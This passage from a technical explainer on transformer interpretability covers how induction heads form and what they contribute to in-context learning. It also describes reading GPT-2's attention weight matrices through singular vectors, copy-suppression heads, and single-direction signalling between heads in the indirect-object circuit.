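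Ablation is the strongest of the six lines of evidence. Olsson and colleagues removed single heads from their small models more than 50,000 times, at many stages of training. In the attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. Removing induction heads also reduced the difference in small models with feed-forward blocks, but the effect is harder to interpret there because some in-context learning may arise from attention and feed-forward blocks working together. They did no ablations on the full-scale models.

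For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives only a few selected examples. Some heads in its 13-billion-parameter model copy random tokens and also match more abstract patterns. When the same sentence appears in English, French and German, one head attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next, even where the word order differs. Another handles lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, it puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. The translation head copies random tokens only weakly, scoring 0.20 compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally. The examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than copy, but they don't show how much of in-context learning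 this explains.

The fifth argument follows from the mechanism. A longer context contains more earlier cases to match, so induction heads must lower the loss on late tokens to some extent. In the two-layer attention-only model, no other mechanism seems able to do so.

The last argument is that the measurements look alike from the smallest multi-layer models to the largest, so the simplest assumption is that the mechanism is the same. The main alternative, which Olsson and colleagues also raise, is that other circuits that combine heads across layers form during the same period of training. Larger models have more heads and so more room for such circuits, which could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

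This is how the researchers rate each line as support for the claim that induction heads do most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small attention-only models | Small models with feed-forward blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous change | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
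| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Examples of abstract matching | None | None | Plausibility only |
| Known mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Similarity across sizes | None | None | Analogy |

The evidence is therefore causal for small attention-only models and mainly correlational for large ones. Apart from the few examples of abstract matching, all of it concerns the token-loss difference.

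### Why induction heads form suddenly

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, reproduced the sudden change in a task small enough for controlled experiments. They gave a two-layer attention-only transformer two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model could find the answer only in the context. For a long time it guessed between the two labels shown and was right half the time. Then the loss dropped, accuracy rose to 99.99%, and heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label.

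All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet it reached 98% accuracy with the other seven switched off. Removing heads one at a time would therefore make each one seem unimportant. Each head could also learn the task with the others disabled throughout training, but it took longer. The extra heads therefore speed up learning, although they aren't necessary for the final performance.

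To find out why the drop is sudden, Singh and colleagues held parts of the circuit in working order from the start of training, a method they call clamping. The reasoning comes from a toy model, which they write with vectors. In a version with single numbers, a model has to learn $a$, $b$ and $c$ so that their product is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

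$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc),$$

so $a$ hardly moves while $b$ and $c$ are small, and the same holds for each of the others. If all three start at 0.1, the product needs 5.0 units of time to grow from 0.001 to 0.008, and only another 4.5 to reach 0.73. If $b$ and $c$ equal 1 from the start, $a$ reaches 0.73 after 1.2 units, and the error shrinks smoothly from the beginning. A long plateau followed by a drop is what one should expect from several parts that are of little use without each other, even if each is easy to learn once the others are in place.

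Singh and colleagues applied clamping to a model with one active head in the second layer:

| Clamped from the start | Still to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
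| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

The researchers conclude that the model has to learn three parts before the loss drops: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys in the induction head, and the copying of the label to the output. Copying can also delay the drop, although earlier explanations focused on the first two parts because copying seemed easy. Increasing the number of different characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the drop.

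### How long the circuit takes to form

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a similar task mathematically. The input is $N$ pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again. Their transformer has two layers with one head each. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so that different kinds of information stay in separate slots, as in the four-token worked example.

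With item vectors of $D$ dimensions, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or about 115,000 for $D = 64$. Muşat and colleagues prove that training can change only 19 independent quantities, however large $D$ is. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every training step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. Because rotating all the items then leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, the average gradient can only strengthen or weaken a connection between two slots as a whole, equally in every direction. One such connection compares the current item with the item recorded at each label.

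In the experiments, three of the 19 quantities grew large, and together they form an induction head:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it, as a previous-token head does.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label that has recorded the same item.
- $\gamma$ passes the retrieved label to the output.

When the researchers let only these three change, the loss followed almost the same curve and fell slightly sooner. They proved the limit of 19 but only observed the reduction to three.

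For a model with only these three quantities, Muşat and colleagues prove that $\gamma$ always emerges first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$, the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them. Untrained attention returns an average of the whole context, which contains a little of the correct label, so passing it to the output already helps. That gives $\gamma$ a gradient proportional to $1/N$. Once $\gamma$ is in place, better attention in the second layer begins to help. But the untrained first layer also takes averages, so each label contains only a faint trace of its item, and $\beta$ grows at a rate proportional to $1/N^2$. By the time $\alpha$ begins to matter, the rest of the circuit is in place and $\alpha$ grows quickly. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that supplying the previous-token attention in advance hardly changes the loss curve.

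The total training time is proportional to $N^2$ for large $N$, so doubling the number of pairs in the context roughly quadruples it. The proof of this bound needs further assumptions, including that all input vectors are perpendicular and that the question always concerns the last pair.

In this account, the crude early solution of averaging the context helps the model reach the next step. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* found evidence that simpler solutions can also delay the one a model ends up with. Its transformers were trained on Markov chains. Their predictions were uniform at first, then followed the frequency of each token in the context, and then changed rapidly to what usually follows the current token.

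### Which data and settings produce induction heads

Induction heads appear suddenly, but the preparation for them seems to be gradual. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated how much individual training samples contribute to their formation and found that the influential samples were spread evenly over the whole of training. In the model studied, the heads emerged between steps 1,400 and 1,500, and influential samples taken from earlier or later stages also worked in this window. The heads continued to develop even when 95% of the samples in the window did not count toward training.

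How much text a model needs depends on the training set-up. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of the GPT-2 type on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size $B$, which is the number of sequences per weight update, and the context size $C$, the number of tokens per sequence. The number of updates before induction heads emerged was close to

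$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}.$$

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. That is less than a fiftieth of the 2.5 billion tokens at which the window began for Olsson and colleagues, so their figure does not apply to all language models. Doubling the batch size reduces updates by about 23% but increases tokens by about 55%. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

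Whether induction heads form also depends on how the training text repeats itself. Aoyama and colleagues distinguish how often a token returns after an earlier occurrence ("James" appears again) from how reliably the same continuation follows it ("Bond" comes next again). They trained 60 small models on artificial text with different values of the two. Induction heads formed when 10% of the tokens were returns and 90% of these had the same continuation as before. They did not form when 90% of the tokens were returns and 10% of these had the same continuation, although the share of repeated pairs was 9% in both cases. A fit to all 60 models gives a minimum reliability of about $0.156 f^{-0.378}$ for a return frequency $f$. By this formula, the same continuation must follow about 37% of the time if 10% of the tokens are returns, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are.

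In entirely artificial text where, apart from the repetition, each token was independent of the one before, no head reached a high prefix-matching score even at the highest rate of repetition. Close to the boundary, it also helped if a few tokens were very common and most were rare, as in natural language, and if tokens fell into categories whose members had similar continuations.

In the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, a longer context reduces the number of updates needed, while Muşat and colleagues prove, seemingly in conflict, that it slows the circuit's formation. Aoyama and colleagues suggest an explanation when discussing another study with a similar conflict. In ordinary text, a longer context provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, but it also makes the right token harder to find. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, every sequence has one question whatever its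 length, so a longer context only adds difficulty. Even on ordinary text, the number of tokens needed grows with context size, though much more slowly than the square of that size.

### Training without an incentive to copy

Many researchers took the sudden change to mean that more complex forms of in-context learning build on induction heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, using a training method they call HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

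Under HAPAX, a token does not count towards the loss if it has already followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. If "James Bond" appears twice, the model still receives the second "Bond" as input but isn't trained to predict it. The second "James" counts, unless the token before it was also the same. The rule also penalizes copying, because when "James" returns and the next token does count, that token has never followed "James" earlier in the context, so predicting "Bond" again can only raise the loss.

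Two more direct methods had failed. When the researchers penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending to neighbouring positions. When they reset the weights of every induction head that appeared, a smaller model ended up with three times as many induction heads as it would otherwise have had.

The ordinary model and the HAPAX model each had a billion parameters and trained for 20,000 steps. The ordinary model learned from 40 billion tokens. HAPAX excluded 31.7% of the positions, which left about 28 billion. The experiment also included a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters and a stricter billion-parameter version of HAPAX, which also excluded pairs similar to earlier ones, leaving 19 billion tokens to learn from.

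At a billion parameters, the HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing repeated random tokens, and the stricter version was 89% less accurate. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them suddenly. Only one head did in the HAPAX model, and it developed gradually. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied. Some prefix matching may survive because previous-token heads have other uses, such as assembling words from several tokens. Inserting activations with previous-token information into an untrained model made some of its random heads match prefixes slightly better.

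The models then had to solve tasks from five examples. In 28 of these tasks the answer is in the prompt, and here HAPAX did significantly worse on 23 and better on one. Accuracy in picking the first of three words, for instance, fell from 95% to 19%. In another 34 tasks, such as giving the capital of a country or the past tense of a verb, the model has to produce the answer itself. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

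| Type of task | Ordinary, 1B | HAPAX, 1B | Ordinary, 2.8B | HAPAX, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.1 | 30.0 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 36.1 | 41.8 |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 21.4 | 24.9 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 9.6 | 13.3 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 41.2 | 23.2 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 23.0 | 25.2 |

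HAPAX had little effect on the overall average, even though the model learned from almost a third fewer tokens. The model did much worse at classifying passages because these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one is often among the five examples and copying helps. When Şahin and colleagues kept the correct answer out of the examples, the HAPAX model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the difference was significant at a billion parameters, and on all 29 such tasks at 2.8 billion.

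That comparison favours HAPAX, however, because a model that avoids repetition has an advantage when the answer is guaranteed to be new. The larger HAPAX model's accuracy at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative rose from 29% to 87% when the examples left out the correct label. The tasks on translation and on word forms and meanings are a fairer test, since their answers rarely appear in the examples and accuracy is almost the same whether or not they are left out. HAPAX did better on both types of task at both model sizes.

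The timing in ordinary training is also evidence that these abilities don't depend on the sudden change. In two additional pairs of runs, the ordinary models' token-loss difference peaked around step 1,600, while the HAPAX models' stayed near zero and later became negative. Yet with both methods, accuracy on the tasks with new answers stayed below 3% until about step 3,000, then rose at similar times. When Şahin and colleagues computed the token-loss difference only from tokens that induction could not predict, HAPAX was slightly ahead, and the gain from context grew gradually.

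A control model was trained with the same number of tokens ignored at random, to check whether HAPAX simply had too little to learn from. After 5,000 steps, the control's loss on new text was 2.70, close to the ordinary model's 2.67, while HAPAX's was 3.76. Most of the difference therefore came from excluding repeated pairs, which also means that much of what the ordinary model gains early in training comes from predicting repetitions.

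A model can thus learn to infer a task from examples without the sudden formation of strong induction heads. It may still need some induction, since about a third of the copying accuracy remained in this experiment. With the stricter version, average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, which could be due to the loss of copying or to training on fewer than half as many tokens. Translation still improved, to 7.9%. Many accuracies are low in every model, and larger models or tasks that require more reasoning may behave differently.

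HAPAX also does not settle what an ordinary model relies on after training. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads from the ordinary model reduced its few-shot accuracy to nearly zero, while the HAPAX models were less sensitive. An ordinary model can therefore come to depend on heads that matter less to a model trained differently. The result does not isolate the induction circuit, though, because previous-token heads have other uses. Function-vector heads also formed under HAPAX and were important for the tasks. Yin and Steinhardt observed that some induction heads turn into function-vector heads during ordinary training, but the HAPAX models had few strong induction heads, which suggests that function-vector heads can form in other ways.

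## Reading the singular vectors of GPT-2's OV matrices as lists of tokens

Ablating a head can show that it matters without showing what it writes. That information is in the weights, but a head's token-to-token map is too large to read entry by entry. Elhage and colleagues searched such maps for large entries and used eigenvalues to summarise each map. They also expected the right matrix decomposition to reveal more.

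In *The singular value decompositions of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable* (2022), Beren Millidge and Sid Black of Conjecture found that many singular vectors of GPT-2's weights correspond to recognisable groups of words. The list of words for a singular vector gives the subject of what that component writes, but the list alone doesn't show whether the head copies those words or suppresses them.

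### From a matrix to a list of words

Most of their examples come from GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, each with 64 dimensions. The method has four steps:

1. Multiply the head's value and output weights to form its OV matrix.
2. Decompose the OV matrix into its 64 components.
3. Multiply a component's write direction by the unembedding, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary.
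4. Sort the tokens by score and read the top of the list.

The scores are the logits that the component would add if its output went straight to the end of the model. The method takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model on any text.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) had already projected all of GPT-2's weights onto the vocabulary. Dar and colleagues split each OV matrix into 64 pairs, each made of one column of the value weights and one row of the output weights. Unlike singular vectors, these pairs depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates between the value and output weights. When Millidge and Black tried Dar and colleagues' code, they found that most single neurons gave lists without a clear theme, and they considered the published examples cherry-picked.

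Two heads in layer 22 illustrate what the singular vectors look like. Head 22.10 is head 10 in layer 22, counting both from zero.

| Component | Top tokens in head 22.10 | Top tokens in head 22.15 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Very frequent words | Very frequent words |
| Second | Writing and written things | Playing |
| Third | Recordings and ways to record | Musicians, theatre and film-making |
| Fifth | Journals, newspapers and reading | Organisations and teams |

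The seventh component of head 22.10 concerns social media, especially Twitter. Millidge and Black often saw heads like this one, with one broad subject whose components cover different aspects of it. Head 22.3 is an exception, because its components concern cold, rain, dogs and the undead, among other things. The tokens listed for its first component seem to be the rarest in the vocabulary, and a reader later spotted "GoldMagikarp" among them. In head 22.2, some lists consist of punctuation and others have no visible theme.

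Each direction gives two lists, one from each end of the ranking, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. The two lists often cover related subjects, and sometimes opposite ones. One component of head 22.3 has words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other.

Millidge and Black also applied the method to random matrices and found no themes, so the themes in trained heads come from training and not from the unembedding alone. A stricter test would use random directions within the 64 dimensions that a trained head writes to. If those gave equally clear lists, the head's output space would be meaningful, but its singular vectors would be no more meaningful than other directions in that space.

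### How many lists are readable

The figures on readability come from the feed-forward blocks, not the OV matrices. Millidge and Black read 960 lists in about six hours, covering the first 40 components of the input weights in every layer of GPT-2 medium. They counted a list as readable if roughly 70–80% of its tokens fitted one theme, and rejected lists that mixed several themes. The share of readable lists rose almost steadily from early to late layers. Within a layer, the first component was usually unreadable, the middle ones were the clearest, and the later ones became less clear.

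For a larger survey, they used GPT-3 to propose a theme for each list and a second prompt to check it. The survey covered the first 30 components of the input and output weights in every feed-forward block of GPT-2 small, medium and large. A list such as "Dog", "kitten", "puppies" and "veterinarian" should pass, while "oats", "coins", "Alley" and "pub" should not. About 70–80% of the lists passed, and the share often rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones.

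Millidge and Black warn that GPT-3 tended to invent themes and that the check only partly corrected this. They also call it a major inconsistency that the automated labels did not reproduce the weaker first component or the decline after the middle ones. Later layers were more readable under both methods, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

The comparison between OV matrices and feed-forward weights rests on impressions, because labelling 50 components of every OV matrix in GPT-2 medium would have meant reading 19,200 lists, or about 100 hours of work. The components of a head tend to share one broad subject, such as law in head 19.5, which has separate components for lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriage. A feed-forward matrix covers many unrelated subjects. Its lists often stay readable past the 50th component, whereas those of OV matrices often deteriorate around the 30th.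 One likely reason is that an OV matrix has only 64 components, while a feed-forward matrix has nearly as many as the residual stream has dimensions.

The method had little success with QK matrices. Millidge and Black suggest that these matrices mostly handle syntax, and give induction as an example. An induction head has to match any token with an earlier copy of itself, so there is no reason for its matching directions to favour one topic.

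### Removing the "fire" component

An OV matrix is the sum of its components, so subtracting $\sigma_k u_k v_k^T$ deletes component $k$. Millidge and Black deleted the component of head 22.3 that writes words for fire, then gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested "fire" as the next word. The log probability of "fire" fell substantially, much more than when they deleted other components of the head. Deleting the "ice" component raised the log probability of "fire".

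This is evidence that the component was active on the prompt and that the next layer did not cancel its effect. But it is a modest test, because the component writes towards "fire" close to the end of the model, so deleting it almost has to lower that logit whenever it is contributing to it. Deleting a single component also rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because many heads and feed-forward blocks seem to do similar work.

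### Why singular values cannot distinguish copying from suppression

The lists so far come from write directions, so they contain the tokens whose logits a component changes, but not the input tokens that cause the change. A component with "fire" at the top of its list might raise "fire" after reading "fire", which would be copying. It might also lower "fire" after reading "fire", or raise it after reading "ice". Singular values can't distinguish raising from lowering, because they are never negative.

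Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "fire" = (1, 0) and "ice" = (0, 1), and the embedding and unembedding leave these vectors unchanged. Here are three possible OV matrices:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad -C = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first head copies, the second suppresses what it attends to, and the third swaps the tokens. All three have singular values 3 and 1:

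| Head | Effect of attending to "fire" | Effect of attending to "ice" | Read direction · write direction | Eigenvalues | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ | "fire" +3 | "ice" +1 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 1 |
| $-C$ | "fire" −3 | "ice" −1 | −1 and −1 | −3 and −1 | −1 |
| $S$ | "ice" +3 | "fire" +1 | 0 and 0 | 1.73 and −1.73 | 0 |

The first component of $-C$ reads (1, 0) and writes (−1, 0). Flipping both signs gives the same component with a write direction of (1, 0), which puts "fire" at the top of the list, as for $C$. Only the relation between the read and write directions differs. They are the same when the head copies, opposite when it suppresses, and perpendicular when it swaps.

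The same comparison works for a real vocabulary, with two token lists for each component. The write list is $W_U u_k$, as before. The read list is $W_E^T v_k$, which gives the extent to which each token's embedding activates the component. Multiplying the two scores of every token and adding up the products measures how well the lists agree. These agreements also determine the sum of the eigenvalues that the copying score uses. As Elhage and colleagues note, that sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries of the token-to-token map, each of which is the effect of a token on its own logit. Splitting the OV matrix into components then gives

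$$\sum_i \lambda_i = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (W_U u_k) \cdot (W_E^T v_k).$$

For the three heads above, the right-hand side is 3 + 1 = 4, −3 − 1 = −4 and 0. The eigenvalues give the sign that the singular values lack, and the singular vectors break the total down by subject. In principle, a head that copies names and suppresses numbers could have a copying score near zero.

Both summaries can hide exceptions. The matrix

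$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ -4 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 3 and 1, so its copying score is 1. But attending to "ice" lowers the logit of "ice" by 1 and raises that of "fire" by 2. To know what happens to a particular token, one has to look at its diagonal entry. Counting signs is also uninformative for the symmetric part of a QK matrix (its average with its transpose), because half the nonzero eigenvalues were negative in all 9,512 heads that O'Desky (2026) examined in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, as the way heads are built almost guarantees.

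Comparing the lists can only reveal copying into the prediction, which an induction head does in the last step of its circuit. Like the copying score, this comparison can miss the copying that previous-token heads do.

### GPT-2's copy-suppressing head

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small does the opposite of copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict a second "love", but head 10.7 attends back to the first one and its output lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

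To test this on the weights, McDougall and colleagues computed the head's token-to-token map and looked at its diagonal. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that same token among the ten that the head suppresses most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, the same was true in 78.24% of cases where the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token. When the researchers removed everything the head does apart from copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

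The diagonal of this map must therefore be overwhelmingly negative, and the sum of its eigenvalues must be negative too. By the formula above, the read and write lists of the head's components must on balance oppose each other. You could not tell this from the write lists alone, because a list of city names, for example, could look just like one from a head that copies cities.

The effect of such a head on answers can also be misleading. Previous work had called heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small factual recall heads. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the model 10,000 prompts that state a falsehood and then ask for the fact, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". With normal attention, the model gave 412 true answers. When the researchers multiplied the two heads' attention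 to the false answer by ten, it gave 5,274.

Campregher and colleagues then replaced the falsehood in each prompt with the truth. The share of true answers fell below 90% when the heads' attention was five times as strong, and below 70% at ten times. This would not happen if the heads promoted facts. They suppress the answer stated in the prompt, whether or not it is true. In 62% of the original prompts, the true answer also appeared in the subject's name, where the model could copy it. At ten times the normal attention, the model gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts, but only 23% of the others.

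Campregher and colleagues also made token lists from the singular vectors of a larger model, Pythia-6.9B. The head that most promotes the true answer over the copied falsehood has clear lists of places and languages, and it strongly affects questions on those subjects. The lists for the head that most promotes the copied falsehood are almost entirely grammatical tokens. A third head, 24.5, has lists of places that nearly all belong to English-speaking Commonwealth countries. It promotes the falsehood when the answer is a location and the truth when the answer is a language. Its lists suggest which questions the head affects, but not which answer it promotes.

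### Objections to reading the lists

Readers of Millidge and Black's post raised several objections, and other work adds more. The most technical is that components with nearly equal singular values are unstable. Suppose a head copies "fire" and "ice" with equal strength, so that its matrix is twice the identity. One valid decomposition has a component for each token. Another, equally valid, has one component with both tokens at the top of its list and a second with "fire" at one end and "ice" at the other. In the post's plot, nearly all the singular values seemed to be at about the same level, and one reader concluded that only the space spanned by the vectors was well defined.

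Millidge replied that the plot was misleading because it extended past the 64th component, where the singular values drop to zero. On a logarithmic scale, this drop made the first 64 values look alike. A corrected plot showed them declining roughly exponentially to about 0.6, with no value very close to the next.

This answers the objection better for the first few components, whose values fall fastest, than for the rest. If the values fell from 10 to 0.6 by the same proportion at each step, each would be only about 4% smaller than the one before, and the last two would differ by less than 0.03. A small change to the matrix could mix components whose values are this close. In head 22.10, the third and fourth components both concern recordings, and the fifth and sixth both concern newspapers and reading, which is consistent with mixing. The test for copying is less affected, because when singular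 values are equal, rotating the vectors changes the individual lists but not the total agreement between read and write lists.

A second limit is that the 64 components must be perpendicular, so they cannot separate a larger number of overlapping features. One reader proposed sparse coding, which looks for a larger set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Millidge agreed that singular vectors would miss many directions, but thought they might still capture a useful average of similar ones.

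The themes may also partly reflect which words tend to occur together in text, a simpler origin than the model's own processing. A reader pointed out that latent semantic analysis, an older search technique, applies singular value decomposition to a table of how often each word occurs in each document. It too produces readable themes, sometimes with opposites at the two ends. The random-matrix test does not rule out this explanation, because only a trained matrix contains such word statistics.

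Lists for early layers are especially hard to interpret, because heads there don't have to write in the output vocabulary. Millidge and Black found few readable lists before about layer 5 of GPT-2 medium, but an unreadable list may only mean that the wrong vocabulary was used. Read lists have a similar problem. McDougall and colleagues report that in GPT-2 small, removing the original token embedding after the first feed-forward block slightly improves the loss, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers evidently rely on the version of the token that this block writes. For head 10.7, the researchers therefore used the block's output in place of the embedding, and a read list made with the ordinary embedding could be wrong.

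Even a readable list of tokens only partly describes its singular vector. When Millidge and Black converted a singular vector's top tokens back into a direction, its cosine similarity with the original was only about 0.5, so it accounts for about a quarter of the original's squared length. They don't know why the match is so poor and suspect that a better conversion exists. The lists also depend on how vectors are converted to tokens. Dar and colleagues use the transpose of the embedding matrix because the top tokens from the exact inverse represented the original vector badly.

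A direction can be readable even if the model doesn't use it for a given task, and the "fire" experiment tested only one case. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) later searched for the directions that GPT-2 needs for particular tasks. They found that only a small share of directions mattered, and that some of these were still hard to interpret.

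## How heads in GPT-2 small signal to later heads through single directions

A list of tokens relates a singular vector to the model's vocabulary, but much of what a head writes affects the prediction only through later heads. Another way to interpret a write direction is to find the heads that read it, which works even if the direction matches no group of words. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found heads in GPT-2 small that pass information to later heads along only one or two directions of the residual stream. By changing the signal on these directions, they could choose which word a later head attended to. The one connection they tested between a previous-token head and an induction head did not work this way.

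### The indirect-object circuit

Merullo and colleagues started from a circuit that was already well understood. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of such sentences. The average difference is 3.56, so the correct name is typically about 35 times as likely as the subject.

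To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used path patching. They ran the model on one sentence but replaced what a head sends to a particular later component with its value from a sentence with other names. If the logit difference drops, the path matters. Working backwards from the output, they identified 26 heads. Three kinds do the main work:

- **Duplicate-token heads**, such as 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first and record that the name is a repetition and where it first occurred.
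- **Inhibition heads** (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend from the final "to" to the second "John" and bring this information to the end of the sentence.
- **Mover heads** (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from the final "to" to a name and copy it into the prediction. The output of the inhibition heads makes them avoid "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

The circuit also includes the copy-suppressing heads 10.7 and 11.10. Its induction heads have an unusual role. At the second "John", they attend to the token after the first "John", as usual, but the inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as information about where "John" first occurred.

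The position of the repeated name matters more than the name itself. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with output from sentences with different position information. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they changed the inhibition heads directly. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

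The circuit contains an example of each kind of composition. Duplicate-token heads affect the values of inhibition heads, inhibition heads affect the queries of mover heads, and previous-token heads affect the keys of induction heads.

### Scoring one component at a time

If these connections exist in the weights, composition scores should reveal them. Merullo and colleagues first calculated the scores for whole matrices, but pairs of heads known to work together did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

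They then split the earlier head's OV matrix into its components and scored each one separately. For query composition, the score of a component with write direction $w_b$ is

$$s_b = \frac{\lVert (W_{QK}^{(2)})^T w_b \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F}.$$

The component's singular value $\tau_b$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the original formula, so it cancels. The result measures how strongly the later head reads this direction, regardless of how strongly the earlier head writes it.

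The square of the whole-matrix score is a weighted average of the squared component scores:

$$\frac{\sum_b \tau_b^2\, s_b^2}{\sum_b \tau_b^2}.$$

This is why one perfectly aligned pair of directions hardly changes the whole-matrix score. It stands out among the component scores. When the singular values are equal, the aligned direction scores 0.125 and a random one scores about 0.036.

Merullo and colleagues number the components of each head in GPT-2 small from zero, so 8.6.2 is the third-largest component of inhibition head 8.6. Its score with mover head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for the head's components. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant component. Two components of duplicate-token head 3.0, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, scored far above the rest with the inhibition heads. On long sequences of random tokens, their directions separated repeated tokens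 from new ones quite well.

### Deleting and scaling a component

A high score shows that a later head can read a direction, but the model might still make little use of it. Merullo and colleagues therefore measured an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the indirect object minus its attention to the first mention of the subject. The score is 1 if all the attention is on "Mary", −1 if all of it is on the first "John", and 0 if the two receive equal attention.

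Each deletion experiment removed one component by setting its singular value to zero. Deleting the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, though it had little effect in head 7.3. A 7–14% reduction is substantial for one of 64 components in one of four heads that do similar work, but it also means that no single component is indispensable.

In a stricter test, they kept only one component in each inhibition head. When they kept the component that composed best, the inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, so one direction per head preserved almost half of the effect. When they kept the component with the largest singular value instead, the score was only 0.04. The direction a head writes to most strongly is therefore not necessarily the one that carries the signal.

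To find out what the signal means, the researchers replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of one write direction. Half of their 200 sentences mentioned the indirect object first, and half mentioned the subject first. For component 8.10.1, negative multiples made head 9.9 attend less to the first name and positive multiples made it attend less to the second, whichever of them was the subject. In "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", a positive multiple favours the correct answer and a negative one favours "John". Random heads and other components did not have this effect.

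The direction therefore encodes a position, as Wang and colleagues had concluded from activations. The signal in this experiment contained nothing from the sentence, since the researchers took the direction from the weights and chose the multiple themselves. They could also switch the avoided name by intervening one step earlier in the circuit, where they added vectors from the two-dimensional space of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 at one of the names.

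Finally, they patched the inhibition heads' directions between pairs of sentences that differed minimally. The fractional logit-difference decrease averaged 97.5%, where 0% means the patch left the model's preference for the correct name unchanged, 100% means it removed that preference, and more than 100% means it reversed it. Interchange accuracy, the share of cases in which the model predicted the wrong name after the patch, was 35%.

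### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can change the output in the expected way even if the model never uses that direction to carry the information.

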